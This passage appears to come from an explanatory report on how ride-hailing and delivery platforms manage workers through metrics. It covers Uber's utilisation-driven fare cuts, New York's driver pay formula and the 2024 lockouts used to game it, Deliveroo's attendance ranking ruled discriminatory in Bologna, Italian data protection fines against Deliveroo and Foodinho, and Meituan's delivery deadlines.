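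According to Hall and colleagues, the Uber team that set fares looked mainly at driver utilisation, which helped determine how deeply Uber cut fares in each city in January 2015 and January 2016. Uber was therefore measuring drivers' idle time, and it responded by lowering fares so that drivers would be busier, although drivers would generally have preferred higher fares and more waiting. Leaked Uber spreadsheets, which the press described at the time, showed how many extra trips a driver would need to make up for a cut, but the calculations left out how drivers and passengers would react.

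### When too few drivers are idle

A platform needs some idle drivers. When too few cars are idle, matching each rider with the closest driver leads to "wild goose chases," in which each long pickup makes the next one longer.

Castillo and colleagues analyse this failure by dividing drivers into three groups:

*L* = *I* + *tQ* + *TQ*

*L* is the number of drivers working and *I* the number who are idle. *Q* is the number of trips per hour, *t* the average length of a trip and *T* the average pickup time. At any moment, *tQ* drivers are carrying passengers and *TQ* are on their way to them. Rearranging the formula gives the number of trips that the drivers can provide:

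*Q* = (*L* − *I*) / (*t* + *T*)

Putting an idle driver to work raises the top of this fraction. But it also leaves fewer idle cars, which lengthens pickups and raises the bottom. At first the gain outweighs the loss, and then the balance reverses. Applying the formula to the district above, with 20 drivers and the square-root relation, gives these results:

| Idle drivers (average) | Driving to pickups | Carrying passengers | Pickup time (minutes) | Trips per hour | Earnings per driver-hour |
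|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 31 | $12.47 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 43 | $17.14 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 7.7 | 45 | $17.94 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 40 | $16.05 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 19.0 | 34 | $13.78 |

Twenty drivers can provide at most about 45 trips an hour, so they cannot serve all 60 requests. If the software keeps sending the closest free driver to every request, however distant, the district moves towards the bottom row. More than half the drivers are then on their way to a pickup, and the 20 drivers together complete fewer trips and earn less than they did with three cars idle. Some log off, which makes pickups even longer because fewer drivers are covering the same area.

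This problem arises because an app commits a driver to a passenger who may be several kilometres away. Taxis hailed in the street do not have it, because the trip begins as soon as the taxi stops.

The theory also gives a way to detect a wild goose chase, which begins when the ratio of idle drivers to drivers heading to pickups falls below a threshold. The threshold is the percentage by which pickup times fall when the number of idle drivers rises by 1%. For Manhattan, it is between 0.25 and 0.5. Castillo and colleagues checked this against Uber trips there from December 2016 to February 2017, divided into half-hour periods. The ratio was below 0.5 in 11.4% of the periods and below 0.25 in 1.4%. As it fell towards 0.5 and below, pickup times rose sharply, and so did cancellations, mostly because passengers gave up on drivers who were too far away. This happened even though Uber was using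 surge pricing, which reacted strongly only once the ratio had dropped to about 0.3.

In their simulations, setting the price 30% below the best level cut total welfare (which includes the benefits to passengers, drivers and the company) by 41%, while setting it 30% too high cut welfare by less than 4%. A platform that is unsure how many idle drivers it needs therefore has a good reason to aim for too many. This is probably the strongest defence of the idle time in the example, but it justifies only a safety margin of waiting cars.

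Platforms could instead refuse to match passengers with distant drivers. Passengers would then wait without knowing when a car would come, and Uber's product managers disliked the idea because people want to see a car on the map immediately. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), the published version of the research, concludes that some changes to matching can prevent wild goose chases, but that surge pricing works better. One of its three authors worked for Uber. The finding depends on how much weight one gives to passengers who cannot afford the surge price.

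### Empty cars and traffic

Idle drivers also take up space on the road. To measure how much, Rosaia (2024), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, collected data from the apps of two large platforms in New York City from mid-May to mid-July 2019. A dense grid of simulated users requested prices every few seconds, and each reply listed the nearest free cars and their recent movements. Rosaia combined this data with the city's trip records to work out what drivers were doing in an area that accounted for about three quarters of the city's ride-hailing trips.

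On average, each square kilometre had 42 drivers working. Of these, 22 were carrying passengers, 5 were driving to a pickup and 15 were idle. Passengers waited about three and a half minutes. Utilisation, the share of working time drivers spent carrying passengers, was 53%.

Some of that empty time is unavoidable, because some trips end where no new passenger is waiting. But Rosaia finds that competition adds to it. Drivers were available on both apps at once for less than 5% of their idle time, so an idle driver on one platform usually did nothing to shorten waits on the other, and each company needed its own pool of waiting cars. Rosaia estimates with an economic model that this separation wasted 15% of all driver hours, and that prices above cost wasted another 9%.

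A merger would reduce traffic by about 10% in the model, but higher prices would cost passengers $82 million a year. Letting idle drivers receive requests from both companies, while the companies still competed on price, would cut traffic by 7.5% and lower prices. These simulated results depend on how well the model predicts the companies' pricing.

The best-known evidence that ride-hailing as a whole, rather than waiting drivers in particular, makes traffic worse comes from San Francisco. In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019), Gregory Erhardt and colleagues combined trip data collected from the Uber and Lyft apps with measured travel times. They compared 2010, when ride-hailing hardly existed, with 2016, and used a model of travel in the city to estimate congestion in 2016 without ride-hailing. Time lost to congestion on weekdays rose by 62% over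 those six years, compared with an estimated 22% without ride-hailing. By this estimate, ride-hailing caused nearly two thirds of the increase.

The result covers one dense city and depends on the model, since nobody could observe San Francisco in 2016 without Uber and Lyft. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026), a review of later research, reports much more mixed findings. (Jonathan D. Hall is a different economist from Uber's Jonathan V. Hall, who co-wrote the study of fares.) Cairncross and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a 2026 meta-analysis and found estimated effects on travel times ranging from a 4.5% decrease to a 29% increase. The average was close to zero and not statistically significant.

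San Francisco's estimate could still be right even though the average is near zero. Hall expects effects to vary with a city's density, public transport and parking. A ride that replaces a bus journey adds a car to the road, while one that replaces a private car trip may avoid circling for parking. Differences in method could also explain part of the range of estimates.

None of these congestion estimates isolates the effect of keeping drivers idle. They also include cars carrying passengers, and an idle car may be parked. In the fare study's data for July 2017, drivers moved about 30% more slowly without passengers than with them, which suggests that some were standing still.

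Hall describes a model by Zhang and Nie (2022) in which requiring platforms to keep their drivers busy makes congestion worse. To meet the required utilisation, the platform cuts fares in the crowded city centre, where extra passengers are easiest to find. There are fewer empty cars but more trips, and traffic slows down. The minimum utilisation rate fails because it, too, is a proxy for what the city wants, which is less traffic, and the platform can meet it by adding traffic. A fee on each solo trip worked better in the model.

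### Lyft's pay guarantee

Lyft tried a different way to attract drivers in February 2024. It guaranteed them at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees, and made up any shortfall. It also began showing drivers how much the passenger paid for each ride and how much Lyft kept. Before that, drivers saw their own earnings for each ride, but saw passenger payments only as a total at the end of the week.

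The policy started in some large markets three months before it reached the rest of the country. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used this delay to study the policy's effects in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. Their data covered about 47 million rides. Drivers came under the policy once they finished a trip in the Los Angeles market, so Li and colleagues could compare them with similar drivers who had not yet done so. In the strictest of their four comparisons, they compared 1,335 drivers who worked only in Los Angeles before the change with the same drivers a year earlier.

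Drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the comparison. Hourly earnings rose by 18% in the strictest comparison and by more in the others. Utilisation also increased, as did Lyft's revenue per hour from these drivers. Li and colleagues call the policy a "win-win-win" for drivers, passengers and the company. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research.

The study counts hours only from when a driver accepts a ride to when the passenger gets out, because the data did not record when drivers were available. Utilisation is the share of those hours with a passenger in the car, so driving to the pickup lowers it but waiting between rides does not. If drivers waited longer between rides, neither hours nor utilisation would show it, and hourly earnings would look higher than they were. The study's results may therefore be consistent with the example, in which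 more driver presence means lower utilisation and lower pay.

Another difficulty is that the averages include every driver in every week, and weeks without any driving appear to count as zeros. Drivers averaged 5.2 active hours a week and had passengers for 3.8 of them, or 73%. Yet average utilisation in the same data is only 34%, about what we would expect if more than half the weeks were zeros. A policy that persuaded people to drive in more weeks would therefore raise average utilisation and average hourly earnings even if nobody earned more per hour of work, so the increase in hours is more convincing than the size of the increase in pay.

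The number of times people opened the app to consider a ride rose by about 3% in the Los Angeles market compared with neighbouring markets, and waits in the busiest small areas fell by about 3%. This is evidence that having more drivers increases demand, as the defender of the platform would expect, but the response is small compared with the increase in drivers' hours. Part of Lyft's gain in driver presence may also have come at Uber's expense, since preliminary results show that the policy had a larger effect on people who drove for more than one company.

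Once drivers could see how Lyft divided each fare, they cancelled slightly more of the rides they had accepted, and their passengers waited about 2% longer on average. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers became choosier. The share of their trips that began in high-demand areas rose by 17%, and the share at peak hours by 7%. As drivers shifted towards these areas, their supply across the region became slightly more unequal, which matters for neighbourhoods that already had few cars.

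## New York City: a pay rule based on busy time, and the lockouts that followed

In February 2019, New York City became the first place in the United States to set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers. The rule raises the minimum a company must pay per trip when drivers spend more of their time waiting. Uber and Lyft later locked drivers out of their apps, which cut the recorded waiting time without giving anyone more work.

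### Low pay and idle time in 2018

The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses taxis and app-based cars. By 2018 about 80,000 drivers worked for the four large app companies, Uber, Lyft, Via and Juno, and many had complained about their pay. The commission drafted a minimum pay standard and hired two economists to assess it. Their report, *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018), used company records of drivers' trips and pay in four sample weeks between September 2016 and October 2017. It subtracted 58 cents a mile from drivers' pay to cover the car, insurance, fuel and licences.

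In the October 2017 week, the median driver earned $14.25 an hour after expenses, and 85% earned less than $17.22. The commission had chosen $17.22 as the equivalent of a $15 minimum wage, adding 90 cents for time off and $1.32 for the share of payroll tax an employer would normally pay. About 60% of the drivers worked at least 30 hours a week, and 80% had acquired a car wholly or partly for the job, so they could not easily leave when pay fell.

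Drivers spent about 25 minutes of each hour without a passenger, a utilisation rate of 58%. Parrott and Reich attributed this to the companies' need for idle cars to keep waits short. The utilisation rate, like all the New York figures below, counts driving to a pickup as time without a passenger. The commission had no records of when drivers logged on or off, so Parrott and Reich counted a shift as running from the start of a driver's first trip to the end of the last.

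Raising pay per trip might not have helped drivers for long, as the study of Uber's fares later showed, and the commission had no power to cap the number of drivers. Parrott and Reich therefore favoured a formula that would give the companies a reason to keep drivers busy.

### The pay formula

The formula sets a minimum for each trip:

minimum pay = (mile rate × miles + minute rate × minutes) / *U*

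*U* is utilisation, which the 2018 proposal would measure separately for each company over the previous quarter. The proposal set the mile rate at $0.58, to cover expenses, and the minute rate at $0.287, which is $17.22 divided by 60. A trip with a base of $10 would pay $17.24 at 58% utilisation and $18.87 at 53%.

The division makes up for the time that drivers spend waiting. At 58%, a driver has a passenger for 34.8 minutes of an hour and earns about 49.5 cents for each of those minutes, or $17.22 in total. At 53%, the driver has a passenger for only 31.8 minutes but earns about 54 cents for each, so the total is still $17.22. The company pays for the extra idle time and can save money by reducing that time.

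Parrott and Reich expected the companies to raise utilisation by admitting fewer new drivers, assigning drivers their next ride before the current one ended and promoting shared rides. They estimated that raising it from 58% to 62% would cover about half the cost of the pay rise and lengthen passengers' average wait by 12 to 15 seconds. They assumed that a company could choose how many drivers to admit but not how long each driver stayed on the app.

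In *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (2020), Koustas, Parrott and Reich analysed 500 million trips and found that drivers' pay rose by about 9% in the rule's first year. Fares rose slightly, but not much more than in Chicago, which had no such rule. Two of the three researchers had helped design the New York standard.

### How a lockout raises utilisation

A company can control drivers' time on the app by refusing to let them log in. Suppose drivers are logged on for 100 hours and have passengers for 50 of them, so utilisation is 50%. If the company blocks them for 15 of the idle hours, utilisation rises to 50 / 85, or 58.8%, although they have carried no more passengers. Keeping them logged on for all 100 hours and finding them 8.8 more hours of work would give the same figure. The table compares the two approaches, using the $17.22 standard and assuming that *U* follows actual utilisation.

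| | Hours with passengers | Hours logged on | Utilisation | Drivers' pay after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 100 | 50% | $1,722 |
| After finding more work | 58.8 | 100 | 58.8% | $1,722 |
| After a lockout | 50 | 85 | 58.8% | $1,464 |

After the lockout, drivers carry the same passengers for 15% less. This is reward hacking, carried out by companies under a regulator's formula.

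Hiring fewer drivers could also remove 15 idle hours and bring the share of busy time to 58.8%. But unlike someone Uber never hired, a locked-out driver may have bought a car for the job and already be out working. Parrott and Reich counted time as work if people could not use it as they chose. A driver who loses access mid-shift, without knowing for how long, can do little except wait or go home.

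By 2024 the formula also contained a threshold target. The commission calculated one utilisation rate for all the companies together. If the rate for a calendar year was at least 53%, it set *U* at 58% for the following year. If the rate was lower, *U* became the actual figure from March. A drop from 53% to 52.9% would therefore raise pay for every trip by nearly 10%, from $17.24 to $18.90 for a trip with a $10 base. At 52.9%, the companies could have reached 53% by removing one in every 250 idle hours.

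The threshold already favoured the companies. *U* was set at 58% but actual utilisation was 53%, so drivers received only 91% of the intended pay for their time. The shared rate also weakened the original incentive, because a company that admitted too many drivers raised its rival's costs as well as its own.

### The lockouts of 2024

The companies had already restricted drivers' access under the pay rule in 2019, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025). The 2024 lockouts began in May, when Uber started blocking drivers at what it called times of low demand. By late June, some drivers were reporting that their pay had fallen by as much as half, and Lyft was threatening to lock drivers out too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). Lyft began its own lockouts soon afterward.

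In July the city reached an agreement with both companies. Uber agreed to end its lockouts by Labor Day, in early September, and Lyft agreed to raise its own utilisation to 50% for the year, according to *Driver lockouts and utilization rates in the for-hire vehicle industry* (2024), citymeetings.nyc's record of the commissioner's testimony. Uber stopped in September, but Lyft was still locking drivers out in December.

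Amadou Diallo, who drove full-time for Uber and Lyft, said his earnings on a good weekend day had fallen from as much as $350 to less than $200 before expenses. He sometimes could not log in to Lyft in New York for a whole week, so he went to New Jersey to get access. His account comes from a New York Times article that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted as *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law* (2024).

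No public data showed how common the lockouts were, so Bloomberg News asked drivers to send screenshots over WhatsApp. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts*, by the Bloomberg reporter Leon Yin, describes the method. Over three weeks from mid-August, nearly 900 drivers sent more than 7,300 screenshots. Reporters checked the company, date and time on each one and discarded any they could not confirm. They also collected prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes.

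The screenshots showed lockouts at practically every hour of the day. Uber blocked drivers 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts happened near areas with surge pricing, and in nearly half of these cases the surge then increased. This is hard to reconcile with Uber's statement that it restricted access when demand was low, though demand can be high in one district and low across the city. The drivers were volunteers and made up only about 1% of the city's total, so the screenshots cannot show what share of all drivers lost access, or for how long.

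The effect on pay is harder to establish. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers, surveyed more than 5,000 of them, and 67% said they had lost at least $5,000 between late May and early December, though drivers with large losses had the most reason to answer. Uber replied that drivers had on average earned more, completed more trips and spent more time online than a year earlier. The city's data showed higher pay for full-time drivers in every month from May to October. But the city had raised pay per trip by 3.49% in February, and an average for full-time drivers may leave out those whose hours the lockouts cut below full-time.

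Neither company denied the lockouts, and both blamed the rule. Uber told Bloomberg that it could either restrict access when demand was low or remove drivers from the app entirely. Lyft said it had tried for months to raise its utilisation in other ways and started lockouts only after Uber did. Lyft had a competitive reason to follow, because drivers locked out of one app could log in to the other and lower that company's utilisation. A commission spokesman answered that no rule required lockouts: "It's a choice they are making." Reich, who had helped design the formula, called the lockouts an effort to "game the formula".

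The lockouts appear to have raised utilisation. In March 2025 the commission testified that the companies had artificially pushed it back above 53%, according to citymeetings.nyc (2025). Bloomberg estimated from six months of trip records that each company had withheld millions of dollars in pay, while the NYC Comptroller (2024) gave a figure of hundreds of millions. Both estimates depend on how low utilisation would have fallen without the lockouts, which nobody could observe. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, opened an investigation into whether Uber and Lyft had illegally coordinated to limit drivers' pay.

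### The new rules

The commission voted unanimously on 25 June 2025 to change the rules (amNewYork, 2025), and the new pay rates took effect on 1 August. The main change was to hold *U* constant. The commission still publishes utilisation, but it no longer recalculates pay from it each year and can change the rate only through a public rule-making process. A lockout therefore no longer automatically lowers the next year's pay.

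The formula now has two utilisation rates. For the minute rate, *U* is 53.3%, the share of logged-on time that drivers spent with a passenger. For the mile rate, *U* is 68.5%, the share of miles that they drove with a passenger. The mile figure is higher because a waiting driver often covers little distance. The commission calculated both figures using data from May 2023 to April 2024, the last twelve months before the lockouts. After a new study of drivers' costs, it also raised the mile rate to $0.85 before division by *U*.

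In August 2025, minimum pay for a sample trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes rose to $29.07, which according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission was 5% more than in 2024. An inflation adjustment had already raised pay in March, and the rates on the commission's *Driver Pay Rates* page give $28.76 for the same trip in July, so the August change added only about 1%. Pay per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659, while pay per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241. As a result, drivers earned more on slow trips but less on any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour. For example, the change cut pay for a 15-mile trip in half an hour by 2.5%.

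The rules allow lockouts, but a company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver has logged on, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, except for reasons such as misconduct or a missing licence. Each violation carries a $500 fine. These limits are meant to make lockouts more predictable so that drivers can make other plans. Drivers still lose the day's income, and one driver who commented on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's proposal (2025) warned that the notice requirement left room for more lockouts.

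A further amendment in September 2025 adjusted the per-mile rate for trips that end outside the city. In March 2026 the minimums rose by 3.36% with inflation, to $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute.

### The aim, the formula and the count

Uber disputed how much drivers needed and published a study in which the average driver earned more than twice the city's minimum wage after expenses. It also petitioned the commission to lower the rates because petrol and car prices had fallen. Lyft was willing to keep the minimum rates but wanted the city to drop utilisation from the rule, which the rules in California, Washington and Massachusetts don't include. Lyft also argued that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave even more drivers idle.

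The companies' complaint about the formula has some merit, because it rewarded them for reducing idle hours, and when demand is flat, that usually means some people drive less. The drivers' side answers that the companies created the surplus of drivers themselves. The commission found that the companies had kept admitting new drivers for years without enough trips for them, although it had intended them to respond to the rule mainly by limiting new drivers. The Independent Drivers Guild also wanted the city to limit the number of new Uber and Lyft drivers.

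These problems don't make paying for waiting time a bad aim. The 53% threshold was a clear mistake in the formula, because it attached a large sum to a tiny change in utilisation. But lockouts would have saved the companies money even without it, as the table shows. The deeper fault was that the rule counted only the hours when a driver was available for dispatch, which the companies could control.

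Parrott and Reich's cruder measure, which ran from a driver's first trip to the last, would have been harder to manipulate. A lockout in the middle of a shift would still have counted, so utilisation in the example would have remained at 50%. But the measure could also count long breaks that drivers take by choice, such as those between the morning and evening rush hours. A better rule might use the login records and add the time when a company locks drivers out. The commission may soon be able to do this, because the 2025 rules require companies to report when and why they block a driver, and "supply management" is one of the reasons they can give.

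By fixing *U* instead, the commission removed the companies' reward for lockouts, but also much of the pressure on them to keep drivers busy. If the companies admitted so many drivers that utilisation fell to 45%, drivers would receive about 84% of the intended pay for their time until the commission changed the rate. The commission's board would make that decision, and its membership is about to change. Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to the board in November 2026, subject to City Council approval (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026).

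## Deliveroo in Italy: ranking riders by attendance

In Italy, the food delivery company Deliveroo wanted its couriers, known as riders, to turn up for the shifts they had booked, so it let those with the best attendance book new shifts first. On 31 December 2020, the Court of Bologna ruled that this system discriminated against riders who missed shifts for legally protected reasons, such as a strike or an illness.

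### Booking a week's work

Every Monday, riders could book sessions for the following week in a calendar. Deliveroo limited bookings to the number of riders it expected to need in each zone. The 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11 am, the next 25% from 3 pm and everyone else from 5 pm. Later groups could choose only from the sessions that were left.

Two scores decided a rider's group:

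- **Reliability** fell when a rider booked a session and did not attend it. Attending meant logging in during the first 15 minutes, from inside the booked zone.
- **Peak participation** counted how often a rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings, when most people order food.

Both scores measured riders' presence, not their deliveries. Because reliability used a threshold target, a rider who logged in 16 minutes late counted as absent even after working all evening, while logging in on time counted as presence even if the rider refused every order.

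Deliveroo updated the statistics daily and froze them each Sunday, when it told riders their booking time, according to *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), an order by Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy.

Antonio Prisco, a rider who gave evidence for the unions, had been in all three groups. He said he could book up to 40 hours in the first group and 13 to 17 in the second, but only one or two in the third, and sometimes none. This is one rider's experience, but Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that the first group had more choice, and the company advertised this advantage on its website.

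### One missed shift

Suppose two riders, Anna and Bruno, have each booked 60 one-hour sessions over 14 days and attended the first 54. The last six are on a Saturday and include two peak hours in the evening. Anna works all six, but Bruno is ill or on strike and does not log in.

Deliveroo never disclosed how it calculated the statistics. The example assumes riders need 95% reliability for the first group and 85% for the second, and uses Prisco's figures for the hours available.

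| | Anna | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Reliability | 100% | 90% |
| Peak hours attended | 12 | 10 |
| Booking opens on Monday | 11 am | 3 pm |
| Hours available for the next week | up to 40 | 13 to 17 |

Anna can book her usual 30 hours, while Bruno can book 17 at most. He has already lost six hours' pay, and he now loses at least 13 hours of work the next week.

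The absence also affects the booking after that, because it stays in the statistics for 14 days. Deliveroo's website referred to 14 days *worked*. If that was the rule, a missed shift would stay in the statistics for more than four weeks for a rider who worked three days a week. Each absence also counts for more when a rider books fewer sessions. If Bruno booked only 30 sessions in the next two weeks, missing another six would lower his attendance rate by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

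A rider who wanted to strike had four options, none of them satisfactory:

| Option | Effect on the scores | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel at least 24 hours ahead | None | Deliveroo can find a replacement, so the strike has little effect |
| Cancel later | Possibly lower peak participation | The rider may have to book later |
| Stay away without cancelling | Lower reliability, and lower peak participation on weekend evenings | The rider may have to book later |
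| Log in and refuse every order | None on reliability | The rider has to travel to the work zone |

The effect of late cancellation was one of the few facts in dispute. Deliveroo denied that late cancellation affected the statistics, but warned riders on its website that it could. Madelli conceded that it might lower peak participation, though not often. Prisco said late cancellation had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third.

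### The court's reasoning

Three Bologna unions brought the case in December 2019. They belong to CGIL, which *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* (Geiger, 2021) describes as Italy's largest trade union. Deliveroo argued that its riders were self-employed. The court did not have to settle this, because a 2019 law had already extended protection against discrimination to self-employed delivery riders. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, had also held that the ban on discrimination over personal beliefs covers union activity.

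The court found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule here counted every missed session against the rider, and the protected group was riders who took part in strikes. The court applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill, disabled or caring for a sick child.

The unions only had to present facts that suggested discrimination. Deliveroo then had to disprove it, so the company's failure to explain its calculations counted against it. The unions did not have to prove that Deliveroo meant to discriminate. They had alleged that the company introduced the rankings when riders first began to strike, in 2017 and 2018, but the ruling does not depend on this.

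The court relied on the standard contract, Deliveroo's website and witnesses. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, said riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as the day's pay. The ruling gives no figures for how many hours strikers lost, and the law required only a potential disadvantage. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how the system worked than of how much harm it did.

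Deliveroo mainly argued that booking was optional, because riders could log in without a reservation whenever a zone had a free place. Prisco said he had never found a free place. Madelli thought some should always remain, but accepted that bookings could fill certain hours completely. The court held that, in any case, a second way to get work did not make the booking system lawful.

Deliveroo also argued that the system helped riders as a whole, because a cancelled session became available to someone else. The court objected that riders who missed a session or cancelled late had no way to give a legally protected reason, though it did not object to encouraging early cancellation. Deliveroo could still have justified the rule by proving that it was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but the court found that the company had only asserted this.

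On 2 November 2020, before the ruling, Deliveroo stopped using the statistics to rank riders, so the court had no ranking to ban. It ordered the company to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000 in damages plus legal costs. CGIL called the ruling "an epochal turning point", as Lomas (2021) reported in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

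Some legal scholars question whether the discrimination was indirect. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, treats the case as direct discrimination on union grounds. The distinction matters because a company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is necessary, while the law allows very few exceptions for direct discrimination. One argument for Carinci's view is that striking means not turning up for work, so a penalty for absence falls on every striker. An argument against it is that the penalty also falls on riders who are absent for other reasons, such as oversleeping.

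### Why treating all absences alike was decisive

Deliveroo told the court that its system had no information about why riders missed sessions, and that the company did not want any, because riders were self-employed. The court saw this as the source of the discrimination, because the system treated riders who were on strike or ill the same as those who stayed away for trivial reasons.

Madelli said in evidence that Deliveroo excused absences in two cases: when an accident prevented a rider from working consecutive shifts, and when the platform itself failed. Staff then used a program that simulated attendance or removed the missed session from the statistics. The court concluded from this that Deliveroo could correct the scores and had deliberately chosen not to when riders were absent for other reasons.

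To distinguish between absences, the system would have needed the reason for each one, a way to check it and a rule for adjusting both scores. The evidence could be a medical certificate for an illness or the rider's own statement for a strike, made afterwards if necessary because Italian law allows strikes without notice. If Deliveroo removed Bruno's six sessions from the calculation, his reliability would be 54 out of 54, or 100%. It would also have to credit him with two peak hours, because the peak-hours score counts attendance.

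Collecting reasons for absence gives a company sensitive information about riders' health and union activity. Deliveroo could instead have ignored a few absences per rider without asking why, which would have protected someone with a short illness but not someone who was ill for weeks. It eventually stopped using the statistics to determine access to bookings, which required no extra information but also removed the reward for turning up.

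Illness and strikes also differ in how well they predict a rider's later attendance. A rider who misses one Saturday with a fever is probably no less likely to turn up the next week, so the lower score harms the rider and gives Deliveroo a worse forecast. Excusing the absence would make the score more accurate. A rider who joins one strike may well join the next, so the lower score may be accurate for a company that wants riders present at all times. Strikers therefore need a limit on what the company may do with the information, because a better forecast of attendance would not protect them.

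### The data protection decisions

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, inspected Deliveroo's Italian offices in June 2019, before the unions went to court. The company had about 8,000 riders in Italy at the time. In its order of 22 July 2021, the authority found that the booking priority amounted to profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. Deliveroo argued that a later booking time was only a minor inconvenience, but the authority replied that the booking priority could give people work or deny it to them.

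The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can allow such automated decisions where a contract requires them, but people must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The authority found that Deliveroo offered none of these safeguards and did not regularly check its algorithms for errors or discrimination. It fined the company €2.5 million and gave it 60 days to introduce the safeguards. The fine also covered other breaches, such as recording riders' locations every 12 seconds without properly informing them, so its size does not show how seriously the authority took the scoring alone.

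Ending the rankings left questions about a separate algorithm, called Frank, which assigned each order to a rider during a session. Deliveroo said Frank did not use the attendance statistics, but the authority found that the company had not adequately explained how the algorithm worked.

The authority had made a similar decision six weeks earlier about Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) describes an "excellence score" that let riders with more points see the calendar earlier. It had five parts:

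| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% |
| Productivity, including checking in on time and accepting orders within 30 seconds | 35% |
| Customer ratings | 15% |
| Number of orders delivered | 10% |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% |

Refusing an order could affect a rider's booking priority at Foodinho, but not at Deliveroo. Illness could also lower a rider's score. According to a document held by Glovo, riders earned full marks for high-demand hours if they completed 60 orders in those hours over 28 days, and proportionally fewer marks if they completed less than that. A rider who normally reached 60 but was ill for two of the four weeks would complete about 30 and lose 17.5 points out of 100.

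Foodinho left some places in each session open to everyone, to avoid penalising new riders too much. The authority said this did not substantially change how the system worked, and the company had not said how many places it left open. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to verify that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo.

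A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive because it came to 7.29% of Foodinho's annual worldwide turnover, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a small company's fine can exceed 4% of its turnover. On 22 September 2023 the Court of Cassation held that judges can change the amount of a fine as well as annul it, according to Freshfields' *Italian Supreme Court clarifies guidelines for quantifying GDPR sanctions*. The court upheld the authority's appeal and sent the case back, as *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* reports.

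By then the authority was investigating Foodinho again. Sebastian Galassi, a rider, had died after a road accident while making a delivery for the company in Florence on 1 October 2022. The authority opened the case after press reports that Foodinho had disconnected his account (Garante Privacy, 2024). In November 2024 it fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders and banned it from using facial recognition to check their identity (QuotidianoPiù, 2024). Until August 2023, Foodinho's app had also tracked riders when they were off duty, even with the app closed, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

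These decisions applied general data protection law. The section on Uber's dynamic pay covers the EU's newer Platform Work Directive, which deals specifically with automated management of platform workers.

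## Meituan and Ele.me: delivery deadlines that tightened on their own evidence

Meituan and Ele.me, China's two main food delivery companies, scored their couriers largely on whether each order arrived on time, whereas Deliveroo scored its Italian riders on whether they turned up. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* reports that Meituan handles more than 60 million orders a day and has over five million active couriers.

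In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into these deadlines, Lai's *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"). It reported that the time allowed for a delivery had been shrinking for years and that riders kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. It also suggested that their faster times helped to shorten later deadlines.

### From a forecast to a penalty

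A delivery deadline begins as a forecast. The software estimates how long the rider will take to reach the restaurant, when the food will be ready, and how long the ride to the customer and the trip upstairs will take. Huxiu's *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (2026) describes how Meituan models several of these stages separately. Ele.me's model also accounts for the weather, traffic and how many orders the rider is carrying. The companies train such models on past orders.

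The forecast is uncertain, partly because nobody knows exactly when a kitchen will finish. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) argued that a deadline fixed to a single minute misrepresents such an estimate. The platforms nevertheless set one and attached money to it. In 2020, according to Lai, being late had these consequences:

- **Crowdsourced riders**, who choose their own orders and have no base pay, lost half the delivery fee for being even a second late.
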